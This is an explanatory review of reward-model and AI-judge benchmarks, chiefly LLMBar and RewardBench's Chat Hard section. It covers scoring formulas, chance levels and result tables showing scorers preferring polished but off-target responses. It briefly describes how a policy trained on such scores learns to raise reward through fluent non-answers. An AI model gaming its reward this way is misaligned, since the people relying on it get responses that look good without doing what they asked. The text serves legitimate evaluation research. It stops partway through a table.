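# How well off-the-shelf reward models and AI judges follow criteria: benchmark results since 2023

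## Reward models, AI judges and how they are scored

Reward models and AI judges score text written by language models. A reward model is trained on preference data (records of which of two responses a person or another model preferred) and gives any response a number. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses. Developers use the scores from both to train language models. Since 2023, several research groups have built benchmarks to test whether a response that does what the user asked scores higher than one that only looks better.

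*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 response pairs. In one pair, the user asks what happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia. One response reads, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The other is a paragraph that describes Catalonia's location, its language, its weight in the Spanish economy and the long debate over secession, but does not mention the referendum. The short response is correct, but the paragraph has better surface quality, meaning length, polish, tone or format that makes a response look good without making it meet the request. Researchers call this an adversarial pair, and 319 of LLMBar's pairs are of this type.

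A scorer that picks the paragraph harms training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. If the scorer rates the paragraph above the sentence, the update moves the policy towards fluent background that doesn't answer the question. The reward still rises, so the training curve doesn't show the problem. The same error affects best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score.

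### The scorers

The conventional reward model is a language model with a new last layer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who built RewardBench and described it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the usual recipe. Developers copy a language model and replace its final layers with a linear layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They then train it on trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

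$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

averaged over the data. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores tie and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2, so training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down.

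This loss contains no criterion, and the data record which response won but not why. If longer responses usually won, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length without learning what made the good long responses good. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional reward models absorb an implicit criterion through such correlations. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of −14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt, as *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out. Benchmarks therefore compare only responses to the same prompt.

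Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a way to train a policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The finished policy nevertheless contains a reward that anyone with the right two models can compute:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained policy assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model from which training began, and $\beta$ is a constant. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The response whose probability DPO raised by the larger factor therefore gets the higher reward. Lambert and colleagues scored many chat models this way, but only those whose developers had also released the reference model.

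An AI judge needs no training for the job, and its behaviour depends heavily on its prompt. The simplest prompt Zeng and colleagues tried gives the judge an instruction and two outputs, asks which is better and forbids any explanation. Other prompts have the judge reason first, grade a single response on a scale, or use a constraint checklist, which splits the instruction into separate requirements for the judge to mark as met or not met. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) turns the checklist into a score by taking the share of requirements met. Generative reward models fall between AI judges and scalar reward models because they learn from preference data, as scalar models do, but write their verdicts as text.

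The benchmark results below concern off-the-shelf scorers, meaning scorers used as released, with no further training for the criterion at hand.

### Where the criterion stands

A criterion is a stated requirement that a response must meet. A scorer follows the criterion if it prefers the response that meets it, even if the other response is more appealing in other ways. In the Catalonia pair, the criterion is the user's question. In the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), it is a constraint added to the end of the user's prompt, such as answering without the letter u. In both cases the criterion is part of $x$, so a conventional reward model receives it with the rest of the prompt.

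A developer can also give the scorer the criterion as a separate input, often called a principle. Yu and colleagues define the task as computing a score $S(P, Q, X_i)$ for how well each candidate response $X_1, \dots, X_k$ to a prompt $Q$ adheres to a principle $P$. The ranking of the same responses can therefore change with $P$. A customer-service operator may want brevity while a research assistant's users want detail, and a scorer with one fixed standard cannot serve both. PrincipleBench, built by Wang and colleagues, uses 487 samples to measure how well scorers follow principles. In each sample, three annotators agreed that one response fulfils a given principle and the other does not. The principles cover faults such as repetition, irrelevant information and missing key information.

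A developer can easily give an AI judge a principle by writing it into the prompt. Zeng and colleagues did something close to this when they gave the judge general rules that put exact execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail. A conventional reward model has no separate input for a principle. A developer can paste one into the user's prompt, but the training described above doesn't teach the model to judge responses by it.

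Most of the results that follow test criteria inside the user's instruction or the conversation around it. Training on written criteria usually works with the separate kind. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, in which a list of criteria (a rubric) $c_1, \dots, c_K$ becomes one reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

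Each $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires a judge to decide whether a single response satisfies a single criterion, with no second response to compare.

Results on the user's instruction are therefore only indirect evidence about rubric training, and they could mislead in either direction. A scorer that overlooks a requirement buried in a long request may do better when given that requirement as a separate item. *RubricBench* (2026) separates finding requirements from applying them by running the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with a human-written rubric, which it treats as an upper bound. Conversely, a reward model may follow users' requests because the people who labelled its data cared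 about them, yet give no weight to an operator's rule that those people never saw.

### How the benchmarks count

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the correct response. For a reward model, Lambert and colleagues score the two responses separately and count a win when the correct one gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

An AI judge may favour whichever response it reads first. Zeng and colleagues therefore query the judge twice for each pair, with the order swapped, and report both the accuracy averaged over the two orders and the positional agreement rate, which is the share of pairs that get the same verdict both times. The agreement rate distinguishes a judge that always picks the first response from one that guesses at random. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has an agreement rate of 0% and the second 50%. With a prompt that asked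 for reasoning first, the open model Falcon-180B-Chat gave consistent verdicts on only 12% of pairs. For judges that compare pairs, Wang and colleagues apply a stricter rule and count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Two independent guesses pass that test 25% of the time, so figures under this rule are not directly comparable with ordinary pairwise accuracy.

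Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one correct response outscores all three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format to widen the gap between strong scorers and chance. They tested each AI judge in two ways and reported its better result. In the first, the judge sees all four responses and picks the best. In the second, it rates each response alone from 1 to 10, and judges often gave several responses the same rating. A correct response that ties for the top rating earns one point divided by the number of tied responses, so a two-way tie earns half a point.

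Training algorithms often use more than the winner. Many of them compare each response with others to the same prompt and strengthen or weaken it accordingly, so the order of the middle and bottom responses matters as well. Wen and colleagues therefore ask for a ranking and compare it with the human one by Kendall correlation. Take every pair of responses whose correct order is known, count the pairs that the scorer orders correctly ($C$) and those it reverses ($D$), and compute

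$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Four responses form six pairs, so a scorer that orders five correctly and one incorrectly has a correlation of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one −1 and an unrelated one about 0. When no scores tie, $\tau$ equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so 0.2 corresponds to 60% of pairs in the right order and 0.6 to 80%. Wen and colleagues use $\tau_b$, a variant that adjusts for ties. Ties are common with checklists because a list of five requirements allows only six different scores. When scores tie, the conversion between $\tau_b$ and pairwise accuracy is approximate.

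| Measure | What counts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The correct response beats one wrong response | 50% |
| Pairwise accuracy, both orders required | The judge picks the correct response before and after the swap | 25% |
| Positional agreement | The judge gives the same verdict before and after the swap | 50% |
| Best-of-four accuracy | The correct response beats three wrong responses | 25% |
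| Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order minus reversed pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0 |

All of these measure agreement with a reference verdict, not the policy that training produces. Malik and colleagues call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rubrics. Its preference accuracy rose while the fidelity of its rubrics fell, and higher accuracy did not reliably produce better policies.

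### Scores at and below chance

A scorer that is right on 50% of adversarial pairs gives no usable signal about the criterion. Its verdicts may be random, or they may depend on something unrelated, such as the order of the responses. Training on them would not teach a model the criterion, or consistently teach it the opposite.

A score reliably below 50% indicates that the scorer favors some feature the wrong responses share, since noise alone would not produce a score of, say, 30% over hundreds of pairs. In adversarial pairs, the wrong response is deliberately given the better surface quality, so surface quality is the likely cause. A policy trained on the scorer's verdicts on such pairs would learn to improve surface quality at the expense of following the instruction. Reversing those verdicts would raise the score from 30% to 70% on these pairs but would not fix the scorer, because in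 ordinary pairs the better-looking response is often the correct one. If a benchmark's builders kept only the pairs that a certain judge got wrong, that judge will score below chance partly because of selection.

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A scorer that guesses on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so results below about 44% are hard to attribute to chance.

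The same formula limits what the smaller benchmarks can show. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and at an accuracy of 40%

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{160}} \approx 0.039$$

or 3.9 points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 32% to 48%. That is clear of the 25% that guessing gives, but it is wide enough to cover most of the differences between neighbours on a leaderboard. For two scorers at 38% and 42%, the gap of 4 points has a standard error of about 5.5 if their errors are independent. Scorers that run on the same prompts tend to fail on some of the same ones, which makes the true uncertainty smaller, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows by how much.

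### Comparing pairwise and best-of-four results

A best-of-four accuracy of 40% looks worse than a pairwise accuracy of 60%, but the two formats have different chance levels and the numbers need converting. A simple model does this. Suppose that the scores of wrong responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the score of the correct response follows the same distribution with its mean shifted up by $d$, and that all scores are independent. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the correct response beats one wrong response with probability

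$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To beat three, it must exceed each of them, which gives

$$P_{\text{four}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(s-d)\,\Phi(s)^3\,ds$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $s$ is the score of the correct response. Numerical integration yields these values:

| Gap $d$, in standard deviations | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
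|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 36% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 76% | 55% |

A best-of-four accuracy of 40% therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%, which is a real but weak signal. Cubing the pairwise figure gives 26%, which is too low because it treats the three comparisons as independent when they all involve the same correct response. If that response scores high, it is likely to win all three.

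Real scores will not fit the model exactly. One wrong response may score far higher than the other two, which lowers the best-of-four figure below the table's value for the same average gap. Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each instruction-following prompt from a single language model to limit variation in general quality, which probably brings the data closer to the equal-spread assumption. Judges that give tied ratings depart from that assumption. The table is good enough to show whether two results in different formats are roughly alike, but too crude to rank scorers a few points apart.

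## 2023: LLMBar and scores below chance

Before LLMBar, the case for AI judges was based on how often they agreed with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of the crowdworkers who label training data. The models matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs of answers, and one additional person matched it on 66%.

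The 80% figure excludes ties. When ties count as a third verdict, people agreed on 63% of MT-Bench comparisons, and random voting would give 33%. Zeng and colleagues compared this 63% with a random baseline of 50%, which makes the human votes look noisier than they were. The 50% baseline is correct for AlpacaFarm's 66%, because its crowdworkers had to choose one of the two responses.

Even so, a judge could come close to 66% agreement without reading the instruction. The people in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer response 62% of the time, so a rule that always picks the longer one would match a person's verdict about that often. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 66% is agreement with a majority vote. The simulated annotators also preferred the longer response, 64% of the time.

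Zheng and colleagues had already found that padding an answer could make a weak judge prefer it. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. ChatGPT and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

Some of the human labels reflected only taste. In one AlpacaFarm pair, the instruction is to write a yes-or-no question. One response asks whether the reader had lunch today, and the other asks whether the reader attended the meeting. Both follow the instruction, but the dataset labels the lunch question as better. Whether a judge gets credit on such a pair has nothing to do with instruction following.

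### How the pairs were built

Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other objectively does not. To build the 100 natural pairs, they sampled from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², which combines 15 older preference datasets, and then kept, rewrote or discarded each pair. They discarded the lunch pair. Another pair asked for an inverted version of "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean a negated sentence or a reordered one. The researchers changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced a faulty response with "Covered with snow were the trees." The natural pairs are therefore much cleaner than the preference data that a reward model usually trains on.

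The 319 adversarial pairs start from instructions in three public collections (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT). Their four subsets differ in where the wrong response comes from.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same collection |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
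| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer to the actual instruction |
| Manual | 46 | Pairs that the researchers constructed by hand |

One Neighbor pair begins with an instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. Call this instruction $I$ and its collection $\mathcal{D}$. The researchers searched for the closest instruction that was still different enough to need another answer:

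$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, and $\epsilon$ is a cut-off that excludes near-duplicates. The search returned "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" The researchers then had a small open model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answer the original instruction, and it gave 144. For the wrong response, they used the collection's existing answer to the neighbouring instruction, an explanation that ends with the formula $6s^2$. When they checked the pair by hand, they found that 144 was wrong and changed it to 96. In the finished pair, the correct response is just the number 96, and the wrong one is a fluent explanation that never gives the number.

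GPTInst pairs are built in a similar way, but GPT-4 writes the neighbouring instruction, often by swapping a phrase. In one pair, the user asks about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" and the wrong response explains "bigger fish to fry".

GPTOut was harder to produce, because GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answers were mostly either correct or obviously bad. One answer that was kept responds to a request for a nickname with "Nickname". The response labelled correct asks the user for an interesting fact first, and a literal-minded reader could dispute that label.

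Before the final check by hand, the researchers ran four ChatGPT-based judges from AlpacaFarm on each candidate pair in both orders and dropped the pair if a majority of the eight verdicts matched the expected answer. Every remaining pair therefore had at most four correct verdicts. The researchers edited some pairs afterwards, so the verdicts do not always apply to the final text. In the cube example, the filter compared the formula with 144, which a judge had good reason to reject.

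To check the labels, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the pairs judged a random sample of 80. They agreed with each other on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones (95%), or 94% overall. Their accuracy against the labels could differ from these rates. If each person errs independently at the same rate, an accuracy of $a$ produces agreement of $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so 95% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%.

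### What the AI judges scored

Zeng and colleagues tested five language models as judges. The plain prompt asks for a verdict with no explanation. The fullest prompt adds general rules about prioritizing the instruction, up to three questions the judge wrote about what a good response needs, and the judge's own answer as a reference.

| Judge | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Same verdict in both orders (adversarial, plain) | Adversarial, fullest prompt |
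|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 82.8% |
| PaLM2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0% | 47.6% | 39.7% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0% | 32.6% | 75.3% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 53.9% | 38.9% |

The adversarial figures average the four subset scores equally, so Neighbor counts for a quarter although it holds 42% of the pairs. Weighting each subset by its number of pairs lowers ChatGPT's plain-prompt score to about 28% and GPT-4's to about 71%.

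ChatGPT was right on 79% of the natural pairs, close to PaLM2, but its score on the adversarial pairs was barely half of PaLM2's. A developer who tested only on natural pairs would have had little warning of this gap. The judges differed even less on older benchmarks. When Zeng and colleagues ran four of these judges on MT-Bench, LLMEval² and FairEval, the models and prompts all performed about alike.

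Falcon and LLaMA-2 both miss chance, but for different reasons, and the agreement column makes it possible to separate them. A pair on which the verdict changes with the order contributes one right answer and one wrong answer, so

$$\text{right in both orders} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{1 - \text{agreement}}{2}$$

By this calculation, LLaMA-2 was right in both orders on about 20% of adversarial pairs and wrong in both on 55%, so it had a stable preference for the response that fails the instruction. Falcon was right in both orders on about 17% and wrong in both on 22%, and the order of the responses decided the remaining 60%. Its 47.6% accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how it weighs instruction following against polish.

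GPT-4's accuracy changed little when it rated responses instead of comparing them. When it graded each response alone from 0 to 9, its adversarial accuracy was 74.0% with the plain prompt, counting ties as half right. ChatGPT was much less useful in this format because it gave both responses the same grade on 41% to 54% of pairs, depending on the adversarial subset.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters that grades a response from 1 to 5 against a written scale. The scale they gave it covered only instruction following, from "does not follow the instruction at all" to perfect compliance. With this scale alone, Prometheus scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. It scored 59.7% when it also received a reference answer written by GPT-4.

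### Short written reasoning

Many developers expected a judge to do better if it reasoned before giving a verdict. Zeng and colleagues tested this by taking the prompt that contained the general rules and adding a request for a brief explanation.

| Judge | Rules, verdict only | Rules, brief explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 76.6% |
| PaLM2 | 65.2% | 55.1% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 51.4% | 50.4% |
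| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 37.1% | 39.0% |
| ChatGPT | 30.6% | 33.2% |

The two judges clearly above chance got worse, while the two clearly below it gained two or three points, which is within the noise, and stayed below chance. Zeng and colleagues report that the written explanations often leaned further towards the response with better surface quality.

That account fits GPT-4 better than PaLM2. By the arithmetic above, GPT-4 was wrong in both orders on about 15% of adversarial pairs without an explanation and 17% with one, a small change in the expected direction. For PaLM2, that share fell from about 21% to 15%, while the share of pairs on which the order decided the verdict rose from 28% to 60%. PaLM2 lost accuracy mainly because its verdicts became less consistent across orders. A stronger attraction to polished text would have made it wrong in both orders more often.

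These results are for explanations of a few sentences, written by a 2023 model. GPT-4 gained more from writing its own answer first than from writing an explanation. With the rules and that answer as a reference, it scored 82.6%, almost as high as with the fullest prompt.

### What the preference-trained models scored

Zeng and colleagues also scored three models trained on preference data. Two are reward models that Dubois and colleagues trained for AlpacaFarm, one on verdicts from simulated annotators and the other on verdicts from crowdworkers. The third, SteamSHP, reads both responses together and names the better one.

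| Pairs | AlpacaFarm, simulated labels | AlpacaFarm, human labels | SteamSHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.5% |
| Neighbor | 17.9% | 38.1% | 23.1% |
| GPTInst | 20.7% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| GPTOut | 59.6% | 51.1% | 37.2% |
| Manual | 26.1% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial average | 31.1% | 38.0% | 31.1% |

With the four subsets weighted equally, the average from random guessing has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so all three averages are well below chance. On Neighbor, the reward model with simulated labels scored the wrong response higher on 82% of pairs.

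SteamSHP's verdict can also change when the two outputs are swapped, but it stayed the same on 89% of adversarial pairs. It was wrong in both orders on about 63% of them, so the order explains very little of SteamSHP's score.

The reward models had modest scores even on LLMBar's Natural set, where every pair has a clear winner. Part of that set comes from AlpacaFarm, which also supplied the training data for two of the models. The better of those two scored 70.0%, while GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

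### Why scores fall below chance

The filter builds in part of ChatGPT's low score, because the researchers kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that ChatGPT can fall below chance even without this filter. Zeng and colleagues built 89 pairs in which the instruction carries a checkable constraint, such as an exact number of words or a ban on the letter f. LLaMA-7B wrote the response that meets the constraint, and the response that breaks it is the reference answer from the original collection. They describe no ChatGPT filter for these pairs, unlike for the main set. They also built pairs with a negated instruction, which asks for an unhelpful response, and scored the same pairs again with the ordinary instruction. They did filter the negated set with ChatGPT. The results with the rules in the prompt were as follows.

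| Judge | Constraint | Negated instruction | Same responses, ordinary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| PaLM2 | 19.1% | 80.5% | 98.3% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 37.6% | 9.3% | 97.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 21.3% | 5.9% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT | 28.1% | 20.3% | 99.2% |

ChatGPT's 28.1% on the constraint pairs is close to its result on the main adversarial set. PaLM2's result is more surprising, because it scored above chance on the main set but only 19.1% on the constraint pairs. This is probably because a judge that can't reliably count words or spot letters still has to choose a response, and so picks the better-written one.

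In the negated pairs, the two responses stay the same and only the instruction changes, so length, tone and authorship cannot explain a difference between the last two columns. LLaMA-2 chose the helpful response 99% of the time when the user wanted help and 94% of the time when the user asked for the opposite, so its choice hardly depended on that part of the instruction. These pairs show that a judge can overlook an instruction, but they don't show that polish is the cause, because the response LLaMA-2 wrongly chose really was helpful.

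The reward models took no part in the filter, but the scores of the one trained on simulated labels are not fully independent of it. Dubois and colleagues drew its labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, four of which ran on ChatGPT. Those four appear to be the same judges that Zeng and colleagues used in the filter, so this reward model probably learned partly from the judges that selected the test.

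The reward models trained on human labels and on ChatGPT's labels differed only in the source of those labels. Both learned from the same 10,000 instructions, with responses sampled from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. On Neighbor, the human-label model scored 38.1% and the ChatGPT-label model 17.9%, a gap of about four standard errors. Some of the lower score could well be inherited from ChatGPT. But the human-label model also scored below chance, both on Neighbor and in its adversarial average of 38.0%, even though no AI judge supplied its labels.

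A filter can also lower the score of a model that had no connection to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 candidate pairs and that surface quality strongly favours the wrong response in half of them. A reward model is right on 20% of that half and 80% of the other, so its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Now suppose that the same surface features mislead ChatGPT, and that the filter keeps 400 pairs from the first half and 100 from the second. The reward model is right on 80 of the pairs kept from each half, so its accuracy on the filtered set is 160 out of 500, or 32%.

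The real scores are in that range. They are good evidence that the three models fail on many of the pairs that mislead ChatGPT, but they do not establish that the models would score below chance on unfiltered adversarial pairs. The same caution applies to RewardBench, which reuses LLMBar's adversarial pairs in its Chat Hard section. Dubois and colleagues' data suggest a common cause for the shared failures. People preferred responses with lists 69% of the time and simulated annotators did so 63% of the time, and both groups had a similar preference for longer responses. Reward models trained on either kind of label would learn to favour the same features.

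A competing explanation is that scorers may have preferred the stronger writer for reasons beyond polish, such as richer content or fewer small errors. In Neighbor, LLaMA-7B wrote the correct response, while a stronger OpenAI model or a person wrote the wrong one. The training data for the AlpacaFarm reward models did not pair a weak writer's correct answer with a strong writer's irrelevant one, because both responses in each pair came from the same model.

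The GPTOut subset gives some evidence that authorship doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-4, the strongest writer available, wrote every wrong response in it, yet the AlpacaFarm models scored 59.6% and 51.1%, their best adversarial results. With only 47 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so neither score is clearly different from chance. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 to be unhelpful, so it may have written below its usual standard. Scores are lowest where the wrong response is a competent answer written for a different question.

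*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that uses neither the filter nor the weak writer. It consists of pairs of similar instructions with different answers, found in human-preference datasets. For example, one instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the other asks for those in additive models. The benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the matching answer above the answer to the other instruction. Both are answers that people preferred, from the same dataset, so neither has a systematic advantage in surface quality. A scorer that ignored the instruction would get about 50%.

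Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored 53.6% on average across four datasets, ranging from 47.7% on summaries to 60.1% on paraphrases. People, tested on 100 items per evaluation, scored 82.8%. When Shen and colleagues reversed the test by asking which of two instructions a response belonged to, the reward models scored 49.4% and people 81.7%. The reward models had been trained on data from the same four sources as the tests, which should have helped them.

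Together with LLMBar, this result points to two separate faults. The reward models gave little weight to whether a response matched its instruction, which alone would leave a scorer near 50%. They also favoured certain features of the text, which pulled their scores below 50% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and probably helped them score 60% to 70% on its natural pairs. The comparison is limited because Shen and colleagues used different reward models and tested translation, summarisation, paraphrase and question answering, while LLMBar's instructions are mostly open-ended requests.

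Judges can also score below chance when the two answers have similar surface quality. Zeng and colleagues gave judges two worked solutions to the same addition problem, one correct in base 9 and the other correct in base 10 but labelled as base 9. The solutions are nearly identical in length, layout and tone, so the wrong one's only advantage was that base 10 is more familiar. When the instruction called for base 9, GPT-4 picked the right solution 21.3% of the time with the rules prompt and 93.5% with the fullest prompt. The researchers had chosen problems that GPT-4 often failed to solve itself, which also lowers the score, much as the ChatGPT filter does on the main set.

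The size of each effect on the reward models' scores is unknown. In Neighbor pairs, the incorrect response answers the wrong question, is better written and comes from a stronger model, and the filter favours pairs in which this combination leads ChatGPT to choose it. LLMBar has no matched pairs in which one model writes both responses at the same length. The constraint and negated pairs did separate some of these causes for AI judges, but Zeng and colleagues scored the reward models only on the main set.

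## 2024: RewardBench and its Chat Hard section

Zeng and colleagues scored only three models trained on preference data, so developers choosing a reward model in early 2024 had few public results to rely on. They usually tested on held-out data from older preference datasets, where accuracy levels off at 60% to 70% because the labellers disagreed with one another. Several popular newer datasets had no test set. Lambert and colleagues presented RewardBench as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. They ran it on more than 80 models, including chat models and AI judges, and put the results on a public leaderboard.

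RewardBench's four main sections contain 2,985 pairs. Chat (358 pairs) covers open-ended requests with one clearly better answer, and Chat Hard (456) covers trick questions and requests where one answer slightly misses the instruction. Safety (740) tests whether a scorer prefers refusals when a request is dangerous and real answers when a request is harmless but contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) compares correct code or mathematics with answers that contain an error. A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,000 pairs from the older preference datasets.

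Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair has equal weight. In Reasoning, mathematics and code each count for half. Prior Sets has half the weight of the other sections in the overall score because its labels are noisy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

Chat Hard therefore makes up 22% of the total. A model that improved by 10 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and nowhere else would gain only about 1.6 points overall.

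### Chat and Chat Hard

The Chat pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another collection of open-ended requests, and the two answers in a pair usually differ widely in quality. One subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and another pairs MT-Bench answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. RewardBench also includes 95 pairs in which the stronger and weaker models' answers have the same average length. More than ten reward models scored above 90% on these pairs, so those models must have learned something besides length.

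Chat Hard contains 37 pairs from MT-Bench and 419 from LLMBar. Each MT-Bench pair compares an answer rated 7 or 8 with one rated 5 or 6, so the labels depend on small differences in rating. The LLMBar pairs are the 100 natural and 319 adversarial pairs that Zeng and colleagues built, and the adversarial ones make up 70% of Chat Hard. Lambert and colleagues describe the adversarial pairs as two answers in a similar style on slightly different subjects. That description doesn't fit Neighbor, the largest subset, because its wrong answers came from stronger writers than its correct ones.

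On the June 2024 leaderboard, Chat scores were a poor predictor of Chat Hard scores. ArmoRM, the overall leader, is a reward model based on Llama 3 8B that scores several qualities separately and uses a small network to weigh them for each prompt. Starling-RM-34B is based on the larger Yi 34B. The Mistral-7B reward model below is the one published by the account Ray2333, and Prometheus 8x7B is a later version of the open grader that Zeng and colleagues tested.

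| Scorer | Chat | Chat Hard | MT-Bench Hard (37) | Natural (100) | Neighbor (134) | GPTInst (92) | GPTOut (47) | Manual (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 97.8% | 50.7% | 78.4% | 90.0% | 32.8% | 29.3% | 57.4% | 30.4% |
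| Prometheus 8x7B | 93.0% | 47.1% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 29.1% | 32.6% | 59.6% | 41.3% |

ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B tie on Chat, but ArmoRM scores almost 20 points higher on Chat Hard. The Mistral-7B reward model has the highest Chat score of the four but scores 50.7% on Chat Hard.

Some strong AI judges had the same weakness. Claude 3 Opus scored 94.7% on Chat but 60.3% on Chat Hard. Based on its subset scores, it got about 156 of the 319 adversarial pairs right, or 49%, about the same as guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest Chat Hard score in the table, 80.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo had 75.4%.

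### How averaging hides failure

Chat Hard mixes two kinds of pair, and most reward models do well on the smaller kind. Suppose that a scorer has an accuracy of $c$ on the whole section and $n$ on the 137 pairs that are not adversarial. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs is then

$$a = \frac{456\,c - 137\,n}{319}$$

For example, if a model scores 57.2% on Chat Hard and we assume it gets 80% of the 137 pairs right, the formula gives 47% on the adversarial pairs. That is slightly below chance, although the section score is above it.

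Starling-RM-34B has exactly that section score, and its actual result is worse than the illustration. Converting the subset scores into counts of correct pairs gives the following accuracies.

| Scorer | 137 other pairs | 319 adversarial pairs, equal weight per pair | 319 adversarial pairs, equal weight per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
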